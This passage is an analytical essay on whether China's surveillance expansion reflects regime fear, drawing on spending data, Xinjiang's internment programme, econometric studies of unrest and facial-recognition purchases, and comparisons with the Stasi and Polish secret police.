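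If the central government pays 15 per cent of the cost, as Pei's estimate implies, China spent roughly 1.6 trillion yuan on domestic security in 2025, less than the official defence figure of 1.78 trillion. If the central share is 13 per cent, domestic security spending would be slightly higher than defence. Either way, it would be between 1.1 and 1.4 per cent of GDP, a smaller share than in 2017. The economy has slowed sharply since then, so if the party were replacing growth with policing, that share should have risen.

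### Health codes and the protests of November 2022

The pandemic, rather than any protest, fully explains when China built its health-code tracking system. The city of Hangzhou and the technology company Alibaba introduced the codes in February 2020, and other places copied them within weeks. The software assigned each person a colour based on their own health reports, their travel, their contacts and, later, their test results.

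The red health codes meant to keep Henan's bank depositors from protesting in June 2022 were a local abuse. Several rural banks had frozen the depositors' savings that April. An official inquiry found that 1,317 depositors had received red codes, and Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, punished five officials, including a senior member of its political-legal committee. As the institutional explanation predicts, officials whose careers suffer from mass petitions used a tool they already had to try to stop one. Nothing suggests that Beijing had asked them to. The attempt failed, and about a thousand depositors gathered outside the central bank's Zhengzhou branch in July.

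On 24 November 2022 a fire killed ten people in a block of flats in Urumqi. Many Chinese blamed lockdown barriers for trapping the victims. A vigil in Shanghai two days later turned into a protest, and others followed in several large cities and on dozens of campuses. Some demonstrators called for Xi to resign. Pei told Cheung that the protests surprised the leadership partly because the Shanghai vigil fell on a Saturday, when many officials were off duty. The police in Shanghai had to wait for instructions from Beijing while people elsewhere followed the example. He also sees a deeper limit in the system, because the police can use it to watch people already known to be a threat but not to foresee new ones.

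A simple threat explanation does not easily account for what the government did next. It abandoned most pandemic controls in early December, switched off the national travel-tracking app on 13 December, and let the health codes fall out of daily use. After the most widespread political protests since 1989, the party dismantled one of its most intrusive systems because people were protesting against it, among other things. The police kept their cameras and phone tracking and used them to find participants, but the frightened government still made a concession, as Polish leaders often had.

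More recent measures are harder to connect with a particular alarm. After a driver killed 35 people in the city of Zhuhai in November 2024, local authorities began to look for residents who had lost money, jobs or marriages and might want revenge on society. That was plainly a response to an event, though the danger was to the public and not to the party's rule. In April 2025 new rules required operators of cameras in public places to register them with the police, and also banned cameras from places such as hotel rooms. From July 2025 people could use a state-issued online identity to sign in to websites. The companies then learn less about their users, while the state, which runs the system, may learn more. Rules like these could come from a confident bureaucracy as easily as from a nervous one. (Police forces are also adding AI, including a predictive system whose accuracy Vanderbilt University's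 *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (2026) considers unclear.)

### Xinjiang, the hardest case

Xinjiang, the north-western region where about 11 million mostly Muslim Uyghurs live, has had real violence, and surveillance has grown more there than anywhere else in China. The threat explanation should therefore fit Xinjiang best, but the biggest expansion didn't come directly after the worst violence.

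In July 2009 a Uyghur protest in Urumqi turned into riots that, by the official count, killed 197 people, most of them Han Chinese. Zenz finds that before 2009 Xinjiang spent barely more per person on domestic security than the national average. The regional government announced an 88 per cent increase in its own security budget for 2010, and officials installed tens of thousands of cameras. By 2014 spending per person was double the national average. Some of the increase made up for a shortage of police in the region, but the timing leaves little doubt that the riots triggered it.

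A second wave of violence followed. In October 2013 attackers drove a car into a crowd at Tiananmen Square. In March 2014 attackers with knives killed 31 people at Kunming's railway station, and in May bombs killed 39 people in an Urumqi market. The government began a "strike hard" campaign against terrorism that month. In secret speeches that spring, which leaked to the New York Times in 2019, Xi told officials to show "absolutely no mercy". He also worried that militants might use Afghanistan and Syria as bases.

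There were fewer large attacks over the next two years. The major escalation began after August 2016, when the party moved Chen Quanguo from Tibet to run Xinjiang. He advertised roughly 90,000 police jobs in a year and built thousands of small police stations. From spring 2017 the authorities interned a million or more people, by most outside estimates. Xinjiang's security spending rose from 30.05 billion yuan in 2016 to 57.95 billion in 2017. The region has less than 2 per cent of China's population but accounted for about a fifth of the national increase that year.

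The police also built a data system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. It collects records from checkpoints, cameras, phones and officials' visits to people's homes, and flags people whose behaviour matches a list of warning signs. Human Rights Watch, which reverse-engineered the police app in 2019, found that these signs included using an unusual amount of electricity and avoiding the neighbours. Campaign for Uyghurs (2026), an advocacy group, says the platform assesses risk automatically and prompts detention or "re-education". According to leaked police papers, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps and formally arrested 706.

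*Counterterrorism and Preventive Repression* (2020), by Sheena Greitens, Myunghee Lee and Emir Yazici, argues that this happened in 2017, rather than in 2010 or 2014, because Chinese leaders became more afraid between 2014 and 2016 of links between Uyghurs and militant groups abroad. Uyghur fighters had appeared in Syria in significant numbers, and police in South-East Asia had arrested others. According to the paper, the leadership came to see ordinary Uyghurs as vulnerable to militant influence from abroad, so it set out to make the whole population resistant to that influence instead of hunting for individual militants. The paper describes how the leaders saw the danger, and does not claim that the danger was large or that it justified the response.

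A change in perceived foreign danger could explain why repression increased while violence at home was falling. Xi's speeches are good evidence that the fear was sincere, since he gave them in secret and before the expansion. Some of the targeting also fits this explanation, as the authorities recalled passports and treated contact with any of 26 mostly Muslim countries as suspicious.

But much of what happened in the camps had little to do with foreign militants. Inmates studied Mandarin and praised the party. The authorities also locked up secular professors and loyal officials, and they cut the birth rate drastically. In a leaked list of internees from Karakax county, the most common reason for detention was having too many children. Since about 2011, some influential Chinese scholars had argued that the state should stop recognising separate ethnic identities and merge them into one national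 identity. A government with that aim would have acted in much the same way even if no Uyghurs had gone to Syria.

Officials' careers explain some of the speed. The International Campaign for Tibet's *China's "Stability" Norm Entrepreneurship* describes how Chen tested his methods in Tibet from 2011 before taking them to Xinjiang. He joined the Politburo in October 2017. Officials under him who held back took a serious risk. The leaked papers describe a county leader, Wang Yongzhi, who released more than 7,000 internees and was himself detained. Elsewhere in China, the incentives have mostly been promotion and money. *Empowering the Police* (Wang 2014), for example, links police chiefs' rank to police budgets.

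The most convincing reading is that fear and ideology explain different features of the programme. Fear of foreign-inspired terrorism explains why the leadership chose Xinjiang and acted in those years. Assimilationist beliefs explain why it saw language, prayer and large families as the source of the danger, and so why the programme reached almost everyone. If fear of militants had been the only motive, the state would have watched travellers and their contacts closely and left most professors alone. The militant threat did not make the regime weak, since Uyghurs are under 1 per cent of China's population and no militant group came close to threatening party rule.

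### What purchasing records in the borderlands add

*Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the Washington research group C4ADS, examines purchasing records from Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) puts the collection at about 346,000 records. The Five Poisons are the groups the party treats as its gravest internal enemies: Uyghur and Tibetan separatists, Falun Gong, democracy activists and supporters of Taiwan's independence.

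The researchers searched the records for 165 Chinese terms, such as "facial recognition" and "big data", and flagged any contract that contained at least two. *The Paper Trail of Repression* (Introvigne 2026) reports that this search found 368 contracts in Xinjiang, 55 of which named a public security bureau as the buyer. About one record in 300 was flagged, so the headline total mostly reflects how many records the researchers searched. Requiring two terms reduces false matches from contracts for school computers and traffic lights, but it also misses contracts with vague wording.

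The records run from September 2020 to April 2025, after the main escalation in Xinjiang, so they can't show what triggered the build-up there. They do show that buying continued for years after the violence had stopped. Another C4ADS study (2026), based on government documents from 2024 and 2025, finds that China Telecom's Xinjiang subsidiary operates at least four data centres in the region. This persistence could reflect continuing fear, an ideological programme or agencies replacing their equipment.

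Inner Mongolia has extensive surveillance although its Mongols are not among the Five Poisons, which Kondi takes as a sign that the methods spread beyond the groups Beijing fears most. That would suggest officials were copying methods used elsewhere rather than responding to a threat. But in 2020 tens of thousands of Mongol parents and pupils boycotted schools over a switch to teaching in Mandarin, so leaders had a recent reason to worry. In Hong Kong, the police paid a subsidiary of the French company Thales more than $10 million in 2021 and 2023 for palm and fingerprint systems. The purchases came soon after the mass demonstrations of 2019 and the national security law of 2020, though police everywhere buy fingerprint systems.

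The vocabulary in the records suggests mixed motives. Tatlow and Feng quote terms such as "Persons Who Went Abroad and Did Not Return", which a security service worried about foreign links might well use, and "Feel the Party's Kindness and Follow the Party", which has no obvious use in identifying suspects.

### Which steps followed a threat?

China has tens of thousands of protests a year, so every new surveillance programme comes soon after some unrest, whether or not the unrest prompted it. The timing is stronger evidence of a link if the event was unusual, if the decision to start the programme came after it, and if funding and technology hadn't changed at the same time.

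| Step | What came before | Most likely main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Political-legal committees and targets, 1990–91 | Tiananmen and the fall of communism in Eastern Europe | Threat |
| Golden Shield, 1998 | Government computerisation and mass migration | Technology and ordinary policing |
| First grids, 2004 | Mobile devices and digital maps | City services |
| Skynet, mid-2000s | Richer cities, more protests | Money, with some threat |
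| National spending, 2008–11 | Major unrest, but also rapid economic growth | Money |
| Xinjiang, 2009–10 | The Urumqi riots | Threat |
| Sharp Eyes, 2016 | Usable facial recognition | Technology |
| Xinjiang, 2016–17 | Fear of foreign militants, a new regional leader | Threat as ideology defined it |
| Health codes, 2020 | Covid | Public health |

The measures that most clearly followed threats were committees, targets, police recruitment and internment, which relied on organisation and manpower. The national equipment programmes mostly came when China could afford them and the technology worked, even when leaders had been anxious for years. The link with fear is also clearer in where spending rose than in when it rose. From 2007 to 2016 domestic security spending rose by 215 per cent across all provinces, but by 404 per cent in Tibet and 411 per cent in Xinjiang. Zenz finds that by 2016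 both regions, though poor, were spending far more per person than most of the country. In Sichuan, spending grew by 234 per cent province-wide and by 295 per cent in the two Tibetan prefectures, where many people had set themselves on fire in protest.

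## Statistical tests of whether unrest leads to more surveillance

China has so many protests that national timing alone is weak evidence that unrest leads to more surveillance. Comparing hundreds of places over the same months is more informative. If police in a city with unusual unrest soon buy more surveillance equipment than police in calm cities, a national event that affected every city equally can't be the reason.

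*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known comparison of this kind. It covers 344 Chinese prefectures, administrative areas that usually consist of a city and its surrounding countryside.

### What police bought after unrest

The four economists measured unrest using GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports around the world. They found 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. To measure surveillance, they searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for those awarded to any of 7,837 companies working on facial recognition. Police and other security bodies had signed 28,023 of these contracts. In August 2018, for example, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a facial-recognition system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

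For prefecture $i$ in quarter $t$, they estimated

$$\text{AI}_{i,t+1}=\beta\,\text{Unrest}_{it}+\alpha_t+\gamma_i+\delta_t X_i+\varepsilon_{it}.$$

The goal is to estimate $\beta$, the extra police purchases in the quarter after unrest. The term $\gamma_i$ is a *fixed effect* for each prefecture. Shanghai always has more protests and more police contracts than a small town in Gansu. The fixed effect removes such permanent differences by comparing each prefecture with its own usual level. A second fixed effect, $\alpha_t$, removes changes in purchases shared by all prefectures in the same quarter. $X_i$ stands for local conditions such as income, population and government revenue, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ for everything else.

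When unrest rose by one standard deviation, police purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.20 standard deviations. The estimate stayed between 0.196 and 0.205 whichever controls the economists used. The control for revenue matters most, because a booming city might have both more land disputes and more money for cameras. Since adding it hardly changed the estimate, differences in local wealth probably don't explain why police bought more after unrest.

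The timing also suggests that the purchases were a response to unrest. They were only slightly higher before an episode, rose sharply in the quarter after it, and then fell back. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras in the quarter after unrest. A year after buying the technology, however, they hired significantly fewer new officers. Some of the equipment seems to have replaced patrols, so a count of contracts overstates how much surveillance grew overall.

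The size of the effect is hard to judge when it is given in standard deviations. The average prefecture had 2.4 events per quarter, but the standard deviation was 18.5 because a few places had a great many. If we count purchases in contracts, as in the results table, 18.5 additional events led to about 0.7 additional contracts, or about one for every 27 events. This conversion is rough, since an average of 2.4 implies more than twice the 9,267 events reported in the paper's text. Most prefectures presumably never see a jump of 18 events in a quarter, so the result may depend heavily on a small number of large cities.

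### Predicting unrest from thunderstorms

Something else could cause both unrest and purchases. For example, a mayor who demolishes an old neighbourhood may provoke protests from its residents and also order cameras for the new buildings. To deal with this, Beraja and colleagues used the weather as an *instrument*, meaning something that changes the chance of unrest but has no other connection with police contracts. Weather can keep people at home or make it harder for police to move around.

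The researchers started with 18 daily weather measurements, including rain, thunder, wind and visibility. They combined these with one another and with a record of whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day, because good weather doesn't lead to a protest unless people already want to protest. A statistical procedure called LASSO then discarded the combinations that did little to predict unrest, and gave the most weight to thunder on a day with unrest elsewhere. The researchers added up the predicted unrest for each quarter and checked whether police bought more surveillance technology after quarters with more predicted unrest.

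Police did buy more, and the estimates rose from the ordinary 0.20 to between 0.35 and 0.38. Random errors in counting protests pull the ordinary estimate towards zero, which could explain the increase. But the higher figures also depend on one random division of the data. When the economists repeated the analysis with 100 different divisions, the median estimate was 0.24, which is a better summary of the weather evidence and close to the ordinary estimate.

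Weather could also affect purchases in other ways. A city might buy cameras after a flood to watch its rivers and roads, or police might replace equipment destroyed in a storm. Beraja and colleagues found that weather alone did not predict purchases, which is reassuring. But weather alone did not strongly predict unrest either, so the instrument relies on the combination of local weather and unrest elsewhere.

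A subtler problem is that southern China has far more thunderstorms than the north, so in a quarter with many protests around the country, the method predicts different changes in unrest for southern and northern cities. Anything else that made southern police buy more or less than northern police in those quarters could be mistaken for an effect of unrest. The controls for income and revenue remove some of this risk, but probably not all of it. The weather evidence makes a causal link more likely but does not prove one.

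### Unrest in the news and surveillance on paper

GDELT counts events reported in the news, and the Chinese government controls much of the press. Beraja and colleagues respond that censors have generally not blocked reports of local unrest. They also found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which differ in sensitivity. Still, only about a quarter of the events were protests, and nearly half were threats, a category that includes calls for boycotts and statements of dissent.

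The prefecture fixed effects correct for journalists always neglecting a city, but not for changes in coverage. Suppose a scandal draws reporters to a city where workers have been demonstrating for months. Recorded unrest jumps even though no more people are on the streets, and officials order a facial-recognition system because the publicity embarrassed them.

Better protest data may become harder to find. The Strategist, the website of an Australian security think tank, reports that cuts in American funding have endangered the China Dissent Monitor, a database of local protests, and that the Chinese government has already closed the few groups in China doing similar work.

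The purchasing data may include some fairly ordinary equipment, because the 7,837 companies include camera manufacturers such as Hikvision and some of the security contracts come from "smart city" offices. Like other procurement records, the contracts show purchases but not use. They also end in 2019, before the pandemic, the protests of November 2022 and the AI systems that Chinese police are now adding.

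Even perfect data on local unrest would not measure how weak the regime is, since a dispute over unpaid wages in one prefecture does not threaten the party's hold on power. Because unrest can damage local officials' careers, the results also fit the institutional explanation about as well as the threat explanation. Beraja and colleagues examined city leaders' chances of promotion only to see whether ambitious leaders were better at preventing unrest, and did not report whether such leaders bought more surveillance technology after unrest occurred.

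### A local response and a national trend

Police purchases of this technology rose steadily across China from 2013. A comparison between places cannot explain a rise that they all share, because it measures only how the places differ.

| | Contracts before | Contracts after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| City with a riot | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Calm city | 1 | 5 | 4 |

The statistical method subtracts the calm city's increase in contracts from the increase in the city that had the riot, which gives an estimated effect of one contract. Together the two cities signed nine more contracts, and the quarter fixed effect absorbs the other eight. Those eight might reflect cheaper cameras, a grant from Beijing or a frightened Politburo. The comparison can't distinguish between these causes because each affects both cities.

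The published averages give a rough estimate of the share of real purchases that local unrest explains. The average prefecture had 2.4 events per quarter. At one contract for every 27 events, these would account for about 0.09 of the 1.7 contracts its police signed per quarter, or about 5 per cent. The highest of the weather-based estimates raises this to about 10 per cent. The calculation assumes that purchases rise in proportion to unrest, and it counts only those made in the following quarter. It also misses any purchases that officials in calm cities made because they had watched a riot elsewhere and feared one in their own city. But even if the true share were three times as high, most purchases would have some other cause.

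The opportunity explanation may account for much of the rest. Beraja and colleagues found that other public bodies, such as hospitals, schools and state banks, also bought steadily more from facial-recognition companies after 2013. Fear of revolution doesn't explain why hospitals buy software. The central government also paid for part of the growth. ChinaFile's *Budgeting for Surveillance* cites 3.1 billion yuan in central money for the Sharp Eyes camera programme by the end of 2017, and a plan for 250 model cities to spend 10 billion yuan on it between 2016 and 2020.

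Local suppliers and ordinary policing mattered too. In *Keeping an Eye on the Villain*, Feng, Ma and colleagues used the number of camera makers already in a city to predict how densely it would install cameras between 2014 and 2019. They found that crime fell significantly faster in cities with denser networks, especially crime in public view. *The heterogeneous impact of public security cameras on safety perceptions in cities* matched government camera purchases from 2013 to 2017 with a household survey and found that residents felt safer where governments spent more.

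National fear could still lie behind the central money, but contracts contain no evidence of what national leaders believed.

### Does the technology reduce unrest?

The effect of the technology on unrest is hard to measure directly, because police buy it where they expect trouble.

Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather again. They found that weather that usually stirs unrest does so less in prefectures where the police already have more facial-recognition technology. When the police's accumulated purchases were one standard deviation larger, the effect of such weather was about a quarter smaller, and it was more than halved where they had also bought many cameras. Cameras alone made no detectable difference, nor did technology bought by schools and hospitals.

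The evidence that surveillance technology reduces unrest is weaker than the evidence that police buy it after unrest. In the basic version of the test, the 95 per cent range for the reduction runs from almost nothing to about half. Although the weather may be close to random, the amount of technology a police force owns is not, so well-equipped forces may differ in ways the controls miss. Surveillance could also discourage people from telling journalists about a protest, which would reduce recorded unrest more than real unrest.

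*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a newer paper for an August 2026 conference, supports the distinction between cameras and facial recognition. It used software to find cameras in 8.2 million street images and matched their locations with 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial-recognition capacity had fewer protests, particularly if they also had many cameras. Camera density had no reliable effect on a city's total number of protests. Cameras did suppress protests within about 200 metres in the most heavily watched areas, but there were signs that some protesters moved a few streets away.

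Other studies suggest that the results of surveillance depend on the people who act on the information. *Under Watchful Eyes* (Guo, 2024) found that complaints were less likely to grow into unrest where there were more neighbourhood agents, but not where there were more cameras. In many neighbourhoods, these agents start each month with ten points, which affect their pay, and lose two to five if a complaint turns into collective action.

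Local governments now use technology to watch these agents as well. Han Zhang, a sociologist at Brown University, collected 51,611 contracts for surveillance of citizens and of grid workers. Grid workers must carry phones that track them, and must upload photographs to prove they are on patrol. According to the Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026), cities that monitored their grid workers digitally had significantly fewer protests. The number of contracts is therefore an even poorer measure of how closely a city watches its people, since the same equipment can achieve much more when somebody checks that staff use it.

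### Do other governments buy more when they face unrest?

Beraja, Kao and the same two colleagues also studied the international trade in surveillance AI. The 2025 version of *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* covers 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, in which companies from 36 countries sold the technology to buyers in 136. The economists found the deals in company announcements and news reports. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215.

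They then compared each country's purchases from China in turbulent and quiet years. Their main group includes weak democracies as well as autocracies. In these countries, a one-standard-deviation rise in unrest went with a 7 to 10 percentage point higher chance of buying Chinese surveillance AI in the same year. Mature democracies showed no such increase. Purchases of Chinese weapons followed a similar pattern, but Chinese investment in infrastructure did not. This suggests the governments wanted means of control and were not just doing more business with China in general.

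The result is fairly fragile, with standard errors of 4 to 5 percentage points. The 52 autocracies and weak democracies in the main sample averaged only 2.2 Chinese deals each over the whole period, so the result could have been different if a few purchases had happened in other years. The estimate for American exports is larger but much too imprecise to show whether governments facing unrest prefer Chinese suppliers.

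The measure of unrest is also broad, covering twelve types of event that include investigations, coercion and expressions of disapproval. One sample headline is about police in Laos arresting eight activists who were planning a protest. Beraja and colleagues therefore count some of the government's own repression as unrest. A government that has decided on a crackdown may arrest people and buy surveillance equipment in the same year without any rise in protest. Yearly data can't show which came first, although purchases did not rise before turbulent years.

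The study also offers a small test of whether buying surveillance is a sign of weakness. If it is, heavy buyers should lose power more often. Of the 21 autocracies and weak democracies that imported more than the median amount of Chinese surveillance AI during unrest, one became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that imported less. With so few cases, a gap at least this large in the same direction would appear by chance about one time in nine. The comparison also counts only changes to democracy, so it would miss a regime overthrown by its own military.

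## Whether surveillance protects a regime or blinds it

If surveillance makes a regime harder to overthrow, a large surveillance system is poor evidence that the regime is fragile. In China, weather that usually stirs unrest had less effect in prefectures where the police owned more facial-recognition technology, which suggests that surveillance offers some protection. But Erich Honecker and Nicolae Ceauşescu both lost power within weeks of the first large protests against them, despite having secret police forces that people feared. Surveillance may have protected their regimes for years before failing, or it may have hidden the danger from the two leaders until it was too late to respond.

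### What Chinese counties did with the Golden Shield

Xu's theory is that better surveillance leads rulers to detain committed opponents and spend less on co-optation. He tested it by comparing nearly 3,000 Chinese counties, which received the Golden Shield police network at different times. The network's first phase included identity-card readers in hotels, internet cafés and ticket offices, and a list of people the police wanted to watch closely. If a petitioner on the list booked a train to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey.

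In 2006 the police ministry gave awards to about 40 prefectures for completing the first phase. Xu assumes that these had working systems by 2005 and that the other 280 did not. He uses county budgets from 1994 to 2007 to compare how spending changed in the two groups, and estimates that the system led counties to spend 11.6 per cent more on police, prosecutors and courts. A second method, which allows for the possibility that heavy spenders got the system first, gives 3.6 per cent. Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower limits. Equipment costs do not explain the increase, because the central government paid most of them and the county budgets exclude them.

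Security spending rose by 28.8 million yuan more in a county with the system than in one without. Welfare spending rose by 30.7 million yuan less and agricultural spending by 9.9 million less, while education spending hardly differed. This is the shift from co-optation to repression that Xu predicted. The main doubt is that the ministry gave the awards for excellent work, so police chiefs who impressed Beijing might have won larger budgets anyway. However, spending in the two groups had followed similar trends until then.

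To study detentions, Xu used the second phase, in which about 660 counties tested networked street cameras in three waves between 2008 and 2012. The data cover 4,531 detentions from 2006 to 2017, recorded in a database of Chinese political prisoners kept by a commission of the United States Congress. Counties with the cameras detained about 0.1 more activists a year. That nearly doubles the average of 0.13 but amounts to only about 60 more recorded detentions a year across all the pilot counties. The true number is probably higher, since many detentions never reach the database.

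The pilot counties also produced 4.7 per cent less grain and 10.8 per cent less oil crops than the comparison would predict. Xu takes this as a sign that their governments neglected farmers. Counties with new cameras may also have been urbanising quickly and losing farmland, which would make the comparison less reliable, although he adjusts for the size of local farming and industry.

These results show how officials used surveillance, but they don't measure protests or the party's chance of losing power. By 2017 the two groups of counties were detaining similar numbers of activists again. Xu suggests that the police may have run out of dissidents to arrest, which would mean surveillance had worked, or that dissidents had learned to hide, which would mean it was losing its value. His data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

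### Informers and trust

Informers can prevent opposition without anyone going to prison. People planning an illegal strike need colleagues who will keep a secret. If any colleague might be reporting to the police, it is safest to recruit nobody new, so the group stays small. Xu cites research on Guatemala which found that the police could destroy opposition groups by acting against their secret preparations, whereas attacks on open protests led to more dissent.

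Evidence from East Germany suggests that informers reduce trust. The Stasi recruited more densely in some regions than in others. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) compares places on either side of administrative borders, on the assumption that neighbouring areas were otherwise much alike. It also uses an instrumental variable, as studies of Chinese unrest do with weather. Where the Stasi had more informers, people trusted one another and public institutions less, and the difference persisted after reunification. The study also found lower incomes, more unemployment and less self-employment there.

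If the damage informers did to trust was still detectable years after the Stasi closed, informers presumably made it harder to organise opposition while the Stasi was running. But the study measures trust after the regime had fallen, so it can't show how many opposition groups distrust kept from forming. Distrust also didn't save the regime in 1989. Mass protest may need less trust than a conspiracy, because someone who joins a crowd of thousands doesn't have to share a secret.

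### Two societies that look alike

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, explained how a crowd can form without any conspiracy. A person's *threshold* is the number of others who must join before he does. Someone with a threshold of 0 will protest alone, while someone with a threshold of 5 waits until five others are protesting. Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, but ten are enough to show how the model works.

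Suppose the ten people in society A have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The person with threshold 0 starts shouting. That brings in the person with threshold 1, the two of them bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all ten are protesting. Society B is identical except that the second person's threshold is 2 instead of 1. The first person shouts, nobody follows, and the protest ends with one participant.

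In general, if $n_t$ people are protesting now, the number protesting in the next round is

$$n_{t+1}=F(n_t),$$

where $F(n)$ is the number of people whose threshold is $n$ or lower. The crowd stops growing when $F(n)=n$.

| People protesting now | Willing to protest in society A | Willing to protest in society B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 |

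The average threshold is 4.5 in society A and 4.6 in society B, so even an excellent opinion survey would show almost no difference between them. Society B is also less stable than it looks, because if a second person joins for any reason, such as a friendship with the first, everyone else follows.

Kuran added an account of where the thresholds come from. Let $x$ be a person's private opinion, from 0 for complete agreement with the government to 1 for complete agreement with the opposition, and let $S$ be the share of people who publicly support the opposition. The person sides with the opposition when

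$$R_1(S)+N(x)>R_0(1-S)+N(1-x).$$

$R_1$ is the social reward, less any punishment, for publicly supporting the opposition, and $R_0$ is the same for supporting the government. Each increases with the number of people on that side. $N$ is the satisfaction of being honest. Someone who hates the government has a high $x$ and will speak out even when few others have. As Kuran explained in an interview with Mounk, people dislike hiding their opinions, which is why many are ready to stop once enough others have.

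Surveillance makes open opposition riskier, which lowers $R_1$ and raises everyone's threshold. It doesn't change $x$, or perhaps raises it if people resent the police. The model can therefore explain both how surveillance protects a regime and how it misleads one. Suppose the police in society A arrest the person with threshold 0. Nobody else will move first, so a single arrest has prevented a protest by ten people. The ruler would see empty streets and conclude that the arrest had solved his problem. But if food prices then double and everyone's threshold falls by one, the remaining nine have thresholds of 0 to 8, and all nine protest.

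Informers could in principle warn a ruler by reporting what people say in private, but it is harder for them to report how many protesters each person would need to see in the street before joining. Most people have never had to decide that, and the answer depends on what their friends would do. According to Kuran, even the Shah's chief opponent, the Ayatollah Khomeini, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. As late as December, a month before the Shah fled, Khomeini's aides were looking for a country that would take Khomeini when his French visa ran out. The CIA had judged the Shah's position very secure in a study of September 1977. Since even the leader of the revolution did not see it coming, the Shah's secret police can hardly have missed it only because frightened people lied to them.

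The model's weakness is that nobody can observe thresholds in advance, so it can explain any revolt after it happens, along with the calm that came before. *Now out of Never*, in which Kuran applied his theory to Eastern Europe, argues that people who hid their dislike of communism misled everyone, including themselves, about whether an uprising could succeed. That would explain the surprise of 1989, but many other theories would too. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse* (2019) tested Kuran's model in computer simulations to explain why such cascades are possible but rare. Because they are rare, any system that tries to predict them will produce mostly false alarms.

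### What the Stasi knew in 1989

The Stasi failed to predict or stop the revolution that ended it. Historians have offered three explanations: the Stasi lacked information, its ideology distorted what it reported, or the country's leaders were unwilling or unable to act.

The Stasi had information about the organised opposition. On 1 June 1989 it reported on opposition groups and named their leading figures, including Bärbel Bohley and the pastor Rainer Eppelmann, who both helped found new political movements that autumn. It also reported on the local elections in May, people trying to leave for West Germany and their reasons for going. By 2 October it had reported twice on Bohley's New Forum, which was only a few weeks old.

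Popplewell (1992), in *The Stasi and the East German Revolution of 1989*, argues that the problem was how the Stasi interpreted this material. It shared the party's ideological biases, and the distorted picture it gave of society encouraged party leaders to resist reform. Its analysts could not write that people wanted to "emigrate" to West Germany, because they did not regard it as a legitimate state. In September they proposed that the Central Committee form a working group to prepare better arguments against the opposition. They assumed that people were unhappy because nobody had explained the party's policies forcefully enough.

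Information also disappeared as reports moved up the Stasi hierarchy. A former analyst at headquarters recalled that local offices collected candid reports from ordinary people, summarised them and sent them to the district, where officers condensed them again. By the time a report reached him, he said, the original information was gone. He also said that the Stasi had been reporting shortages for years. He was speaking after the collapse, when Stasi staff felt that the party had betrayed them, so he had a motive to claim that the Stasi had warned the party.

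Mielke asked his district chiefs on 31 August whether another 17 June, the date of the 1953 uprising, was about to break out. The head of the Gera office replied that it was not, and that the Stasi was there to prevent one. His confidence was understandable, since few people were demonstrating yet. In Leipzig the Monday demonstrations grew from about 6,000 people on 25 September to about 70,000 on 9 October. The Stasi had informers in the groups that started these marches, but most of the 70,000 belonged to no group, and many had probably not known a week earlier that they would go.

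Thousands of police, soldiers and factory militiamen were waiting in Leipzig on 9 October, but the local leaders decided not to use them. Soviet troops had crushed the 1953 uprising, but this time they stayed in their barracks. Egon Krenz, who replaced Honecker nine days later, afterwards claimed that he had never wanted to use force, though it was in his interest to say so. Some militiamen were unwilling to face the crowds, and local Stasi offices did not carry out the arrests they had planned.

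Ideological reporting probably did the most damage before the autumn, while the leaders might still have made concessions. By October they could see the crowds, and a more accurate report would not have given them Soviet tanks or officers willing to shoot. The Stasi had failed to find out how many ordinary people would join the protests once others had, and Kuran's model suggests that no secret police could have known this reliably.

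### Did the secret police provoke protest in Poland?

Surveillance can also make people angry enough to resist. Hager and Krakowski (2022), in *Does State Repression Spark Protests*, tested this with secret police records from Upper Silesia, an industrial region of southern Poland. They compared the number of officers in each of its 297 municipalities with 276 strikes linked to Solidarity between 1980 and 1986. They also used the value of the "voluntary" Saturday work that the state demanded to measure what they call sabotage, inferring from low output that people had shirked.

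Each additional officer was associated with 0.09 standard deviations more protest and 0.07 standard deviations less sabotage. When Hager and Krakowski compared each municipality with itself over time, the figure for protest rose to 0.16. But only 49 municipalities ever had an officer, and the comparison over time used 182 observations, which at seven years each is 26 municipalities. The police may also have sent more officers to towns where they expected trouble.

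To deal with this, Hager and Krakowski turned to the Catholic Church. In the early years of communist rule, the secret police blackmailed or persuaded some priests into spying, and these priests helped recruit other informers. The Church assigned priests mostly to fill vacancies and had no wish to help the police, so whether a community had a priest the police could corrupt was arguably a matter of chance. Using these priests as an instrument, Hager and Krakowski estimated that an additional officer increased protest by 0.154 standard deviations after adjusting for local conditions.

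That estimate was wrong. Hager and Krakowski (2024) explained in a correction that they had left the adjustments out of the second stage of the calculation. With them included, the effect on protest fell to 0.038, with a standard error of 0.050, so it could easily be zero. The reduction in sabotage grew from 0.128 to 0.171. They point out that the corrected test has few observations and was only one of several pieces of evidence. Still, it was the piece that best addressed the possibility that protest attracted police. Krakowski's *State Surveillance Can Strengthen Opposition to Authoritarian Regimes* (2022) had already presented the original finding to a wider public.

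The interviews behind the study describe a plausible way for surveillance to backfire. In 1977 an opposition group in Katowice suspected a newcomer, Kazimierz Świtoń, of being a police agent. It asked him to join a public hunger strike and accepted him once he agreed. The group's fear of informers had given him a reason to oppose the regime openly. In 62 accounts by dissidents, anger was the emotion most closely associated with surveillance. But these accounts all come from people who became dissidents, and those whom the police frightened into silence had much less reason to record their memories.

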